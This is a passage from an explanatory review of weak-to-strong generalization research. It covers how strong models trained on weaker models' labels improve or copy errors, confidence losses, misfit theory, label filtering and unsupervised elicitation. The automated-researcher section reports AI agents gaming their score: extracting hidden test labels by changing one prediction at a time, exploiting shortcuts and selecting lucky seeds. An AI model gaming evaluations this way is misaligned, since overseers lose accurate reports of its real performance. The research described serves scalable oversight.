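A strong language model that trains on a weaker model's labels tends to become more accurate than the weaker model, though often much less accurate than if it had trained on correct labels. How much it gains depends on how easily it can predict the weaker model's mistakes.

### Why use a weak model as the labeler?

A person can't reliably check a million lines of complicated code, so nobody could give good labels to a model that writes such code, or measure how much bad labels had hurt it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied a version of this problem with existing models. They replaced the person with a small model and mostly used tasks with known answers.

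A typical experiment has three training runs. The models have already been pretrained, meaning they have learned to predict large amounts of text.

1. A small model, the weak supervisor, trains on correct labels for half of a dataset. It then labels the other half.
2. A large model, the strong student, trains on the supervisor's labels.
3. Another copy of the large model trains on correct labels for comparison. Its accuracy is called the strong ceiling.

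The result is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In one experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the supervisor's accuracy was 56.6%, the student's was 60.7% and the ceiling model's was 63.7%. The PGR was 4.1 / 7.1, or about 58%. A more capable student reached 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was only 42%. A higher PGR therefore doesn't always mean a more accurate student.

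Unlike a crowd of labelers, a weak model gives the same answer every time it sees the same example, so asking it again doesn't average out its errors. A student that matched all its labels would have a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0. Burns and colleagues expect ordinary training to produce that result if the student has unlimited data. The student improves on its supervisor only because it fails to match some of the wrong labels.

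EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, suggests that this happens because pretraining has already inclined the student toward the right answers, even though the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for those answers.

### Results by task

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing to pretrain as the smallest. They tested the models on 22 language datasets converted to yes-or-no questions, chess puzzles where the model had to find the best move, and the comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

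| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models are close in size | PGR falls |
| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | PGR stays low |

On chess, large students with very weak supervisors sometimes did worse than the same models with no extra training. Burns and colleagues got better results with bootstrapping, in which the smallest model labeled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labeled new puzzles for the next, and so on up to the largest. Bootstrapping helped large students most. It helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modeling.

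The reward-modeling result means something different because the "correct" labels are people's choices. A PGR of 10% means the student closed a tenth of the gap in predicting those choices. Random slips that are equally likely on every test label can't explain such a low figure, because they shrink both gaps in the PGR formula by the same proportion. Mistakes that labelers share could matter more, since they cause right answers to be scored as wrong. Burns and colleagues leave open why reward modeling went so much worse than the language tasks.

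They found a partial remedy. Before the student saw any weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of the prompts and responses, without telling it which responses people preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points. But some of the responses came from people or stronger models, so this step may also have shown the student better answers than its supervisor could produce.

Later replications have mostly confirmed that students improve on their supervisors. EleutherAI used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion, and the student did better than its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. The size of the gain varies a lot. In 2026, two researchers at Anthropic spent seven days refining four earlier methods on a newer pair of models and recovered 23% of the gap, which served as a baseline for the company's work on automated research.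 *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) finds that a student can do worse than its supervisor when the data differs from what the supervisor was trained on.

### Letting the student disagree

The largest improvement on language tasks came from changing the loss so that the student could keep a confident answer when the supervisor disagreed. Burns and colleagues call this an auxiliary confidence loss. For each batch of examples, it works like this:

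1. The student gives each example a probability of "yes". Suppose it gives one example 0.9.
2. The method turns these probabilities into firm answers, 1 for the half of the batch with the highest probabilities and 0 for the rest. The example becomes a 1.
3. It mixes the firm answer with the supervisor's probability to make a new target, (1 − α) × supervisor + α × firm answer. If the supervisor gave the example 0.4 and α is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85.
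4. The student trains on this target with the usual cross-entropy loss.

As with human labels, the gradient is the student's probability minus the target. On this example, ordinary training would give a gradient of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and push the student hard toward the supervisor's answer. With the new target, the gradient is only 0.05.

The same thing happens when the student is confidently wrong. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.1 and the supervisor correctly gives 0.8, the target is only 0.2, provided the student's firm answer is 0. The student therefore needs to learn the task from the supervisor before its own answers count for much in the target. Burns and colleagues start α at 0 and raise it over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The second step also relies on knowing that about half the answers should be "yes", which is practical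 only when there are few possible labels.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The researchers had tuned their methods on smaller models and only eight of the datasets, so the gain didn't come from tuning to GPT-4. For small students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training.

Other researchers have found smaller effects. In EleutherAI's replication, the confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.135). *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports only a slight improvement. EleutherAI points out that Burns and colleagues also saw little effect with models of similar size, so its result doesn't contradict theirs, though it doesn't confirm the jump to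 80% either.

### Signs that students copy mistakes

On reward modeling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the end of the first pass through the training data. The student hadn't seen any example twice, so it was learning patterns in its supervisor's mistakes rather than memorizing particular labels.

Stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 points on reward modeling and 15 on language tasks, compared with training to the end. Developers can't find that moment without correct labels. On language tasks, stopping when the student best matched new weak labels left PGR about 10 points below its best.

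Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. Suppose a supervisor answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and its student gives the same answer 80% of the time. They can both be right on at most 70% of the questions, so they must both be wrong on at least 10%. The student repeats at least a third of its supervisor's mistakes.

The confidence loss reduced this copying. In a few cases, the student's answers matched the correct labels more often than they matched the weak labels it had trained on.

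Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did. This surprised Burns and colleagues, because a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it gets. They suggest that pretrained models have trouble reproducing a smaller model's errors, at least when training data is limited.

A student's answers can also understate what it has learned. Burns and colleagues trained students on weak labels and then used correct labels to fit a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. On a subset of the language tasks, these probes were right 78% of the time, noticeably more often than the students' own answers. Probes on models that had never trained on the weak labels reached 72%, and full training on correct labels reached 82%. Training on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to find inside the model. But fitting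 the probes required correct labels, which nobody would have on a task that people can't judge.

### Does it matter which mistakes the supervisor makes?

It can matter more than how many mistakes there are. To test this, Burns and colleagues used science questions and the activations of a mid-sized GPT-4-family model. The supervisor was a linear classifier that could use only some of the activations, while the student was a linear classifier that could use all of them. The student could therefore reproduce its supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra activations. They compared the supervisor's labels with two other kinds:

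| Weak labels | Can the student predict the errors? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor's own answers | Yes | Student barely improves on the supervisor |
| Correct answers with random flips, equally accurate overall | No | Student is much more accurate than the labels |
| The supervisor's answers with random flips added | Only the supervisor's own errors | Student is about as accurate as the supervisor was before the flips |

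The last row matches what happens with human labels, where training removes random errors and keeps shared ones.

They then tried several kinds of error on the language tasks. They started with correct labels and flipped as many as a real weak supervisor would get wrong. Each version flipped the labels of a different set of examples: a random set, the longest, the shortest, those on which the ceiling model was least confident, or those on which it was most confidently right. The labels were equally accurate in every version, but PGR varied widely. When the longest examples had the wrong labels, students learned the mistakes much faster than they learned a real supervisor's mistakes. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout training. Li and Cai give a mathematical counterpart, in which supervisors with an average squared error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 or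 6, depending on which errors the student can represent.

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every prompt giving the weak supervisor's answer and asking what the student thought. The student could match its training labels perfectly by repeating that answer. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046, with a margin of error of ±0.108. The loss probably had little effect because a student that repeats its supervisor's answer has no different answer to reinforce.

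People are also likely to make more mistakes on hard questions than on easy ones. Burns and colleagues studied a version of this problem in which the student gets correct labels, but only for easy examples. After this training, large language models often did well on language questions across the full range of difficulty. On chess, models trained on easy puzzles improved on average but did no better on the hardest puzzles than before training.

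### Would the results hold with human supervisors?

Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate people much more easily than the students in their experiments imitated small models. Pretraining data is full of human writing, including human mistakes, but it wasn't designed to teach a model how a smaller model answers questions. A future model with human supervisors could therefore resemble the student that finds the weak supervisor's answer in its prompt.

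The nearest evidence comes from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), which used 12 pairs of newer open models on 15 of the same language tasks. The students averaged 75.1% accuracy at the start and 82.5% after training on labels from supervisors that averaged 79.2%. With correct labels they reached 86.3%, so training on the weak labels closed a little under half the gap between the supervisors' accuracy and 86.3%.

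Students gained less from training on tasks where their mistakes already overlapped more with their supervisor's. The correlation was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after accounting for the difference in accuracy between the two models. In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models made mistakes that were more alike.

This is compatible with the finding that larger students copy fewer mistakes. Burns and colleagues compared students of different sizes with the same small supervisor, while Goel and colleagues compared models of similar ability from different companies. A large model's mistakes could become less like a small model's and more like those of other large models. Neither comparison measures how closely language models' mistakes resemble people's. However, Goel and colleagues cite an earlier study in which image models trained on more data made mistakes more like people's,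 which is a reason to take the warning seriously.

Goel and colleagues also show that the strong ceiling isn't a true upper limit. On questions that the ceiling model got wrong and the supervisor got right, the student was right 42.2% of the time. The student had learned some things from its supervisor that the ceiling model hadn't learned from correct labels, so a student's PGR could in principle exceed 1.

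Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, tested human supervisors directly. They first used small models to write flawed example answers to math, coding and instruction-following tasks. Larger models trained on these answers did better than the small models but copied some of their errors. Ye and colleagues then tried to improve the larger models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons between answers without a separate reward model. DPO helped when the comparisons were correct, but did little or nothing when a small model had made them.

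They had more success when they used the same flawed comparisons to replace bad example answers and then retrained the model. This approach also beat DPO on an instruction-following task where people working under time limits supplied the answers and comparisons. That is some evidence that small models can stand in for people when researchers compare training methods. It doesn't show how much of the gap people's labels recover, or whether models copy people's mistakes more readily than a small model's.

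### Did the students already know the answers?

Burns and colleagues also worry that the students' pretraining data already contained human-level answers. GPT-4's pretraining data almost certainly includes simple science questions like those in their datasets. It also included chess games, but only by fairly strong players (rated 1800 or higher). Training on weak labels may therefore have mostly elicited knowledge the student already had. For the largest models, five correctly labeled examples in the prompt often worked about as well as training on the whole dataset, so this knowledge was easy to elicit. Knowledge that goes beyond what people have written might be harder to elicit.

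The ImageNet experiment avoids part of this problem. Its students were pretrained on unlabeled images, so they had not seen the right answers at that stage, and they still recovered 58% and 42% of the gap. But people are good at naming objects, so this doesn't show that weak labels can elicit abilities beyond our own.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied how the ability to outperform a weaker supervisor develops during pretraining. They took 471 saved versions of two language models with about 7 billion parameters, from early to late in pretraining, and trained each on a smaller model's judgements of which responses were more helpful or less harmful. The earliest versions did worse than their supervisors, but later ones did better. After that point, accuracy fluctuated without improving much.

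So the student's advantage depends on pretraining, but these experiments can't show which part of pretraining matters. A later version has seen more human answers to similar questions and has also become better at understanding text. Replications on the original language datasets have the same problem, because newer models have probably seen similar questions too. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a case where elicitation worked without any outside labels, and the resulting model did better than one trained on human preferences. This suggests that the model already had much of what it needed for that task, and that the one trained on human labels had learned some of their mistakes.

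## When does a student correct its supervisor, and can that be engineered?

A student corrects its supervisor's mistakes when it can't represent those mistakes, or when correct labels on similar examples outweigh them. Researchers have built methods that encourage this, and the best come close to the results of training on correct labels. So far, these methods work unevenly outside the tasks researchers developed them on.

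### Mistakes the student can't represent

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a lower bound on how much a student improves on its supervisor in a simple case. The labels are numbers, the loss is squared error, and the student trains only its last layer, so it can combine the features it learned in pretraining but can't add new ones. The misfit is the student's error on the supervisor's labels after training. If some combination of the student's features gives the correct answers, the student's true error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit.

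For example, suppose each input has six independent coin flips, a to f, each worth +1 or −1. The correct answer is a, but the supervisor answers a + b + c + d + e + f. Its error is b + c + d + e + f, which has an average square of 5. The student's features are a, b and c, so the closest it can get to the supervisor is a + b + c. The misfit between them is d + e + f, which has an average square of 3, and the student's error is b + c, which has an average square of 2.

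The student keeps b and c because it can represent them. If its features also included d, e and f, it would copy the supervisor exactly, with a misfit of 0 and an error of 5, so extra flexibility can make a student worse. In this theory, a strong student is one whose features represent the correct answers better than they represent the supervisor's mistakes.

The proof requires the student's possible functions to form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. Let g be the correct answers, w the supervisor's answers and s the student's answers after training, and write E for the average over examples. If g is in the set, the student could move a small fraction t of the way from s toward g. But s is already as close to w as the student can get, so

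E[(s + t(g − s) − w)²] ≥ E[(s − w)²].

Expanding the left side, dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero gives E[(g − s)(s − w)] ≥ 0. The supervisor's error is

E[(g − w)²] = E[(g − s)²] + E[(s − w)²] + 2E[(g − s)(s − w)],

and the last term can't be negative, so the supervisor's error is at least the student's error plus the misfit. In geometric terms, training projects the supervisor onto the set of functions the student can represent.

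Developers can measure misfit without correct labels, but it guarantees an improvement only if the student can produce the correct answers. Suppose the correct answer in the example is instead a + d + e + f, and the supervisor's labels stay the same. The supervisor's error is 2 and the student's is 5. The misfit is still 3, but the student's error is now 3 higher than its supervisor's, when in the original version it was 3 lower. As in Li and Cai's two worlds, developers can't tell from the labels which version is real. Charikar and colleagues saw the same reversal when a model with better features supervised one with worse features. The student was less accurate than its supervisor by about the amount of the misfit.

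On synthetic data and three datasets of molecular properties, students with better features than their supervisors improved on them by roughly the misfit. For one of the molecular datasets, Charikar and colleagues trained students on eight supervisors and subtracted each student's misfit from its supervisor's error. The student with the lowest result was also the most accurate, though its error was 1.07, above the estimated maximum of 0.90. Choosing a student this way requires some correct labels to measure each supervisor's true error.

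*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification, using KL divergence to measure misfit. KL divergence depends on the order of the two models, and the proof requires the opposite order from the one used in ordinary cross-entropy training. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the way developers usually train classifiers.

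### Correct labels on similar examples

A student that gives similar examples the same label can match a wrong label only by getting some correctly labeled neighbors wrong too. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turn this idea into a bound. Let α be the supervisor's error rate on examples of one class and D the student's rate of disagreement with the supervisor on them. Let c measure how well the correctly and wrongly labeled examples connect. Roughly, any large group containing a share x of the correctly labeled examples has neighbors among at least cx of the wrongly labeled ones. If the student always gives neighbors the same label, then under some further conditions its error is at most

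D + α(1 − 1.5c).

If α is 20%, D is 15% and c is 0.8, the student is wrong on at most 11% of examples. Without the information about neighbors, the limit would be 35%.

Lang and colleagues tested this on movie reviews. Their supervisor was a rule that labeled a review positive if it used "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if it did the reverse, and otherwise left it unlabeled. The student was a linear classifier that used sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

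| Reviews the rule labeled | Estimated c | Rule's error | Student's error (worst of five runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the mistakes on negative reviews but, on balance, none on positive ones, where c was lower. It also learned to classify reviews that contained neither "incredible" nor "horrible", with error rates of 16% on negative reviews and 29% on positive ones. A student that only counted words could have copied the rule exactly by putting all its weight on those two words.

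Lang and colleagues needed correct labels and GPT-4 paraphrases to estimate c, so the theory is more useful for explaining results than for predicting them. It does suggest which human mistakes a student might correct. If labelers wrongly choose the longer answer in a few scattered comparisons, correct labels on similar comparisons can outweigh those mistakes. This doesn't work if labelers make the same mistake throughout a topic, because the similar comparisons are mislabeled too.

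### Learning hard cases, then forgetting them

Suppose a supervisor recognizes dogs by their faces but not by their tails. It correctly labels photos that show both, so a student trained on those labels can learn what dogs' tails look like. The student can then recognize dogs in photos that show only a tail, where its supervisor had to guess.

Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, prove that this can happen with a linear supervisor and a student that has two layers. In their simulation, 30% of inputs had only the hard feature. The supervisor got about half of those wrong, for an overall accuracy of 85%. The student's results depended on how many labels it had:

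- With 75 labels, it matched all of them but was about as accurate as its supervisor on new inputs.
- With 2,000 labels, it became more accurate than its supervisor.
- With 20,000 labels, it was almost perfect early in training and then got worse.

The late decline follows from the gradients. Once the student is confident about the photos with faces, their gradients are close to zero, so training on them no longer improves what it has learned about tails. The photos that show only tails still affect training, and about half of them are mislabeled. The mislabeled ones have the largest gradients because the student's predictions differ from their labels, so training starts to undo what the student learned about tails. Oh and colleagues proved that the early correction occurs but observed the decline only in experiments.

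This is different from random label noise, where more labels bring a model closer to the right answers. In a test with altered images of handwritten digits, a student trained on 500 labels was 1.4 points less accurate than its supervisor, one trained on 1,000 was 2.4 points more accurate, and one trained on 2,500 was only 0.7 points more accurate. The students' accuracy varied by 1 to 4 points between runs, so this pattern is only suggestive.

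### Learning what the supervisor knows

A student can avoid learning its supervisor's mistakes by ignoring the supervisor, but then it also won't learn from the supervisor's correct answers. Goel and colleagues compared the supervisor with a copy of the student trained on correct labels. The students were right on 42.2% of the questions that only the supervisor got right, and on 71.9% of those that only the copy got right.

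A student that was right whenever either the supervisor or the copy was right would have reached 89.2% accuracy, about three points above the usual ceiling. On new questions, though, the students tended to answer as they would have before training.

Goel and colleagues found that students gained more when their mistakes differed more from their supervisor's, but they warn that this link doesn't prove the differences caused the gains. To test that, researchers would have to make a student less like its supervisor without making it less capable, and nobody has a reliable way to do so.

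### Rewriting the labels before training

The student can also improve the labels before it trains on them. In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) asked a small model, Falcon 7B, to answer questions like a pirate. Falcon wrongly said that John Wayne, rather than Paul Newman, played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. After training on answers like this, GPT-3.5 responded in pirate talk when asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", but gave no rhymes.

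The researchers then put some of the small model's answers in the original GPT-3.5's prompt and had it answer the questions again. This time GPT-3.5 picked up the pirate style and correctly named Newman. The researchers call this step refinement, and they train the student on the new answers.

In their theory, a student trained directly on a biased supervisor's labels keeps some of the bias. This is compatible with the misfit result because the student in their model can represent the biased supervisor exactly, so projection removes none of the supervisor's error.

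A follow-up paper, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025), shows that refinement has a limit too. The student has to infer what the developers want from flawed examples. Suppose it correctly infers "pirate" 90% of the time and some other character 10% of the time. One refined answer in ten will be in the wrong style, however many answers it writes. The paper describes a procedure that would remove this error in theory, but the procedure requires knowing the mathematical form of the models' answers and may not be practical for real tasks.

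### An automated search for better methods

In 2026, Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to improve weak-to-strong training. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred. Seven days of human work produced a baseline performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Starting from that baseline, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

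The agents could run experiments, share findings and submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR. Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as changing the weight of each example. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though Anthropic says they still reached almost three times the human score.

The "ground truth" in this task came from preference datasets such as HelpSteer2, which record human judgements. A PGR of 0.97 means that the student predicted those judgements almost as well as a model trained on them. It doesn't mean that the student's judgement was better than people's, since correcting a mistake that people shared would have lowered its score.

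### How one of the methods works

One of the agents' methods, called EM posterior, reached a PGR of 0.78. EM stands for expectation-maximization, the alternating procedure that Dawid and Skene used to estimate labelers' error rates. Here it combines the supervisor's label with the strong model's own opinion:

1. Before any training, the strong model chooses between the two responses several times, with different prompts and with the responses in both orders. The average of its preferences gives a starting probability that response A is better.
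2. For each comparison, the method records how confident the supervisor is, how strong and how stable the strong model's preference is, and whether the two models agree.
3. It uses this information to estimate how often the supervisor would choose A if A were better, and how often if B were better. It picks the estimates that make the supervisor's actual labels most likely.
4. Bayes' rule combines these error rates with the starting probability to give a new label.
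5. The student trains on the new labels. The method then repeats the estimates with the student's predictions in place of the original model's, and does this twice.

Suppose the strong model gives A a probability of 0.8, but the supervisor chooses B. On comparisons like this one, the supervisor chooses B 60% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. The weight for A is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and the weight for B is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the new label gives A a probability of 0.73. If the supervisor were more reliable, with rates of 95% and 5%, the new label would give A a probability of only 0.17.

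The method depends on the strong model making useful judgments before training. If both models are biased toward flattery, the method would also treat their agreement as evidence that the flattering response is better, as would other methods that estimate accuracy from agreement.

A method that reached 0.93 also relied mostly on the strong model. It looked for a pattern in the model's internal activations that changed consistently when the two responses switched places. This pattern could separate better responses from worse ones but didn't indicate which group was better, so the method used the supervisor's labels for that. After some training on those labels, it adjusted the student to give confident answers that didn't depend on the order of the responses.

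### Did the gains carry over?

The researchers applied two of the agents' best methods to new tasks, changing only their settings. The most effective method had a PGR of 0.94 on checking math answers and 0.47 on checking code, which was still twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on math but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's initial predictions, which were much weaker for code than for math. Answers in math and code don't depend on preference, so these figures are better evidence of improved judgement than the 0.97.

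The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In math, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct and told the strong model to choose it. In code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or grouped them by which model had probably written them. Some learned the correct labels by changing one test prediction at a time and watching the PGR. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

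Selection is harder to rule out. The agents could submit unlimited predictions, and in an extreme case one tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had effectively become part of development. They also found that preventing this would require limiting submissions to around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

They then tried EM posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a different set of chat preferences. Accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The strong model's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they asked for those preferences badly, because they had the model answer "A" or "B" without reasoning first. They didn't report a production test of the methods that scored 0.93 and 0.97, so we can infer little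 about those methods from this result.

### Filtering out unreliable labels

Developers can also discard the weak labels that are most likely to be wrong. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small neural network to predict, from a supervisor's internal activations, whether the supervisor's answer was correct. The network learned from questions with known answers and then scored the supervisor's answers to new questions. The student trained only on the highest-scoring answers.

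The table shows some of the results, with the same number of training examples in the last three columns:

| Task and student | Supervisor | Student before training | Unfiltered weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2-7B | 43.1% | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
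| Competition math, Qwen3-4B | 4.3% | 10.9% | 19.6% | 22.0% | 22.9% |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

Filtering helped in every row, but it closed much less of the gap for OLMo2-13B on chess. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure improvement from the untrained student's accuracy, which makes a big difference when the student starts well ahead of its supervisor. If they had measured from the supervisor's accuracy instead, Qwen3-14B would have had a PGR of 0.78 on general knowledge before training on any weak labels.

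Surprisingly, filtered labels sometimes beat correct ones. On chess, about 5% of the labels that passed the filter for Qwen3-14B didn't match the dataset's answer. Replacing them with the dataset's moves lowered accuracy from 44.1% to 43.6%, and a chess engine rated many of the replaced moves as better than the dataset's. Most of the advantage therefore came from which puzzles the filter chose. It favored easier puzzles, but randomly chosen puzzles of the same difficulty gave only 35.9%, so easiness doesn't explain the result either.

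Uzunoğlu and colleagues also used each student as the supervisor of a larger one. At the end of this chain, Qwen3-14B solved 48.2% of the puzzles, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest model.

The filter must be trained on correct labels for a similar task. A filter trained on one set of multiple-choice questions worked on other multiple-choice sets, but filters became less reliable when the format changed, such as from multiple choice to chess. If the training labels contain a shared mistake, the filter will learn to accept answers that repeat that mistake. When the supervisor is a person, developers have no internal activations to read, so they would need some other evidence of which labels to trust.

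## What can train a model when labels no longer help?

A language model can still learn from knowledge it picked up in pretraining, from results that someone can check, and from labelers who know more or have better help. Any of these can correct mistakes that ordinary labelers share, but each also introduces new errors that the model can learn.

### A model that labels its own training data

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which trains a pretrained model on labels that the model produces itself. Developers supply a list of claims, such as "Response A is more helpful than response B", without saying which are true. ICM then searches for the set of labels D with the highest score:

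U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures how well the labels predict one another. ICM computes it by hiding each label in turn, putting the other labeled examples in the prompt, and summing the log probabilities the model gives the hidden labels. I(D) counts contradictions, and α is a weight that starts at 50.

Take four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Suppose the model gives these probabilities:

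| Labels | Probability of each label, given the other three | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | 0 | −21 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.50 | 0 | −139 |
| All true | 0.95 | 4 (each pair counts in both directions) | −14 |

Calling everything true gets the best score, because a label that never changes is easy to predict and the penalty for contradictions is small. ICM therefore also repairs contradictions directly during its search:

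1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. It picks another example, or returns to an earlier one, and chooses the label the model finds likeliest given the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it switches to the consistent combination of labels with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T shrinks over time.

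A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the start, when T is 10, but only about a 2% chance after a thousand steps. This lets the search move away from bad starting labels before it reaches the point where it rejects nearly all such changes.

Llama 3 models learned about as much from ICM's labels as from correct ones:

| Task | ICM's labels | GPT-4o's labels | Correct or human labels |
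|---|---|---|---|
| Checking math solutions | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% |
| Comparing chatbot responses | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% |
| Identifying an author's gender | 79.7% | 77.0% | 80.5% |

For chatbot responses, the last column is based on one person's choice per example, while each test label was the majority choice of four people. ICM's lead there means the model predicted the majority choice better. It could have done so through better judgement or by reproducing mistakes the majority shared.

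The result on misconceptions is probably too high. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues point out in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that ICM's consistency rule for this task came from the correct answers. If several answers to a question were all false, the rule required them to share a label, so recognizing one as false was enough to label the rest.

### When a model knows more than its labelers

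In the author-gender task, the labeler is given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and has to say which one the man wrote. The researchers chose it to study a skill that models have and people mostly lack. They hired five people with extensive experience in reading and writing. These people's labels contained no contradictions, but only 60% were correct on 100 test pairs. A Llama model was right about 80% of the time whether it learned from ICM's labels or from correct ones.

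Shrivastava and colleagues confirmed that the model was more accurate than these labelers, but their results suggest that ICM contributed less than it had seemed to. In their tests, the model was right about 75% of the time without any examples. When they ran the published ICM code on this task, its labels reached about 65% accuracy and then drifted down to 60%. A simpler method, which puts the model's own answers back into its prompt as examples, worked as well as using correct labels.

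On the other three tasks, examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between giving the model no examples and giving it many correct ones. Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, so these examples must have helped mainly by making the task and its format clear.

Correct labels mattered more with a larger training set. Models trained on about 30,000 correctly labeled examples were about 10 points more accurate than those trained on 2,000. With the larger set, the self-labeling methods improved less or not at all, and some fell to nearly chance. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that training on many correct labels teaches a model something new, while self-labeling only elicits what it has already learned.

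Researchers have also used ICM to train a general chatbot. They labeled 5,000 comparisons with a scalable version of the method and the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, trained a reward model on these labels, and used it to train an assistant. They then trained a second assistant with a reward model based on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained on ICM labels did better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding. The scores show how highly a Claude 4 Opus reward model rated each assistant, and its ratings may be biased.

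### Labels still have to say which concept is meant

ICM can't find a preference that the model has no basis for predicting. To show this, its developers built a set of poem comparisons in which the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They asked the model only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

A description of whose preferences matter can sometimes replace the labels. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used ICM to predict the views of particular groups. On a set of international survey questions, ICM's labels worked as well as the true labels (71.7% accuracy against 71.2%). But ICM did not significantly improve predictions for Nigeria or Russia, and predictions for Brazil got worse. Developers would therefore need real answers from a country to know whether they could trust the method there.

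A model may also use the wrong concept when the right one is available. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods that use no labels for the task itself, including a stand-in for ICM that takes less compute. In one test, the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of two math solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy. Another test used political statements with separate labels for whether each was true and which side it favored. Even with a prompt about whether the statements were true, nearly all the methods sorted them by political side.

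Labels that sort statements by political side can be just as coherent as labels that sort them by truth, so a high coherence score wouldn't reveal that a method had sorted by politics instead of truth. Confidence wouldn't reveal it either, since Canavan and colleagues found that the methods were about as confident on political opinions, which had no correct answer, as on math.

A few verified labels can rule out the wrong concept if it often gives different answers from the right one. If the two give the same answer on half the examples, ten randomly chosen verified labels would expose the difference 99.9% of the time. If they do so on 90%, ten labels would expose it only 65% of the time. Verified labels are therefore most useful on examples where the likely concepts conflict, such as a flattering answer that is false.

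### Checkable answers, tests and proofs

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check on the result. A program might compare an answer with an answer key, run tests on a piece of code, or confirm that each step of a formal proof follows. This can reward a correct answer that most labelers would reject, but the check can also be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* collects measurements of how often this happens:

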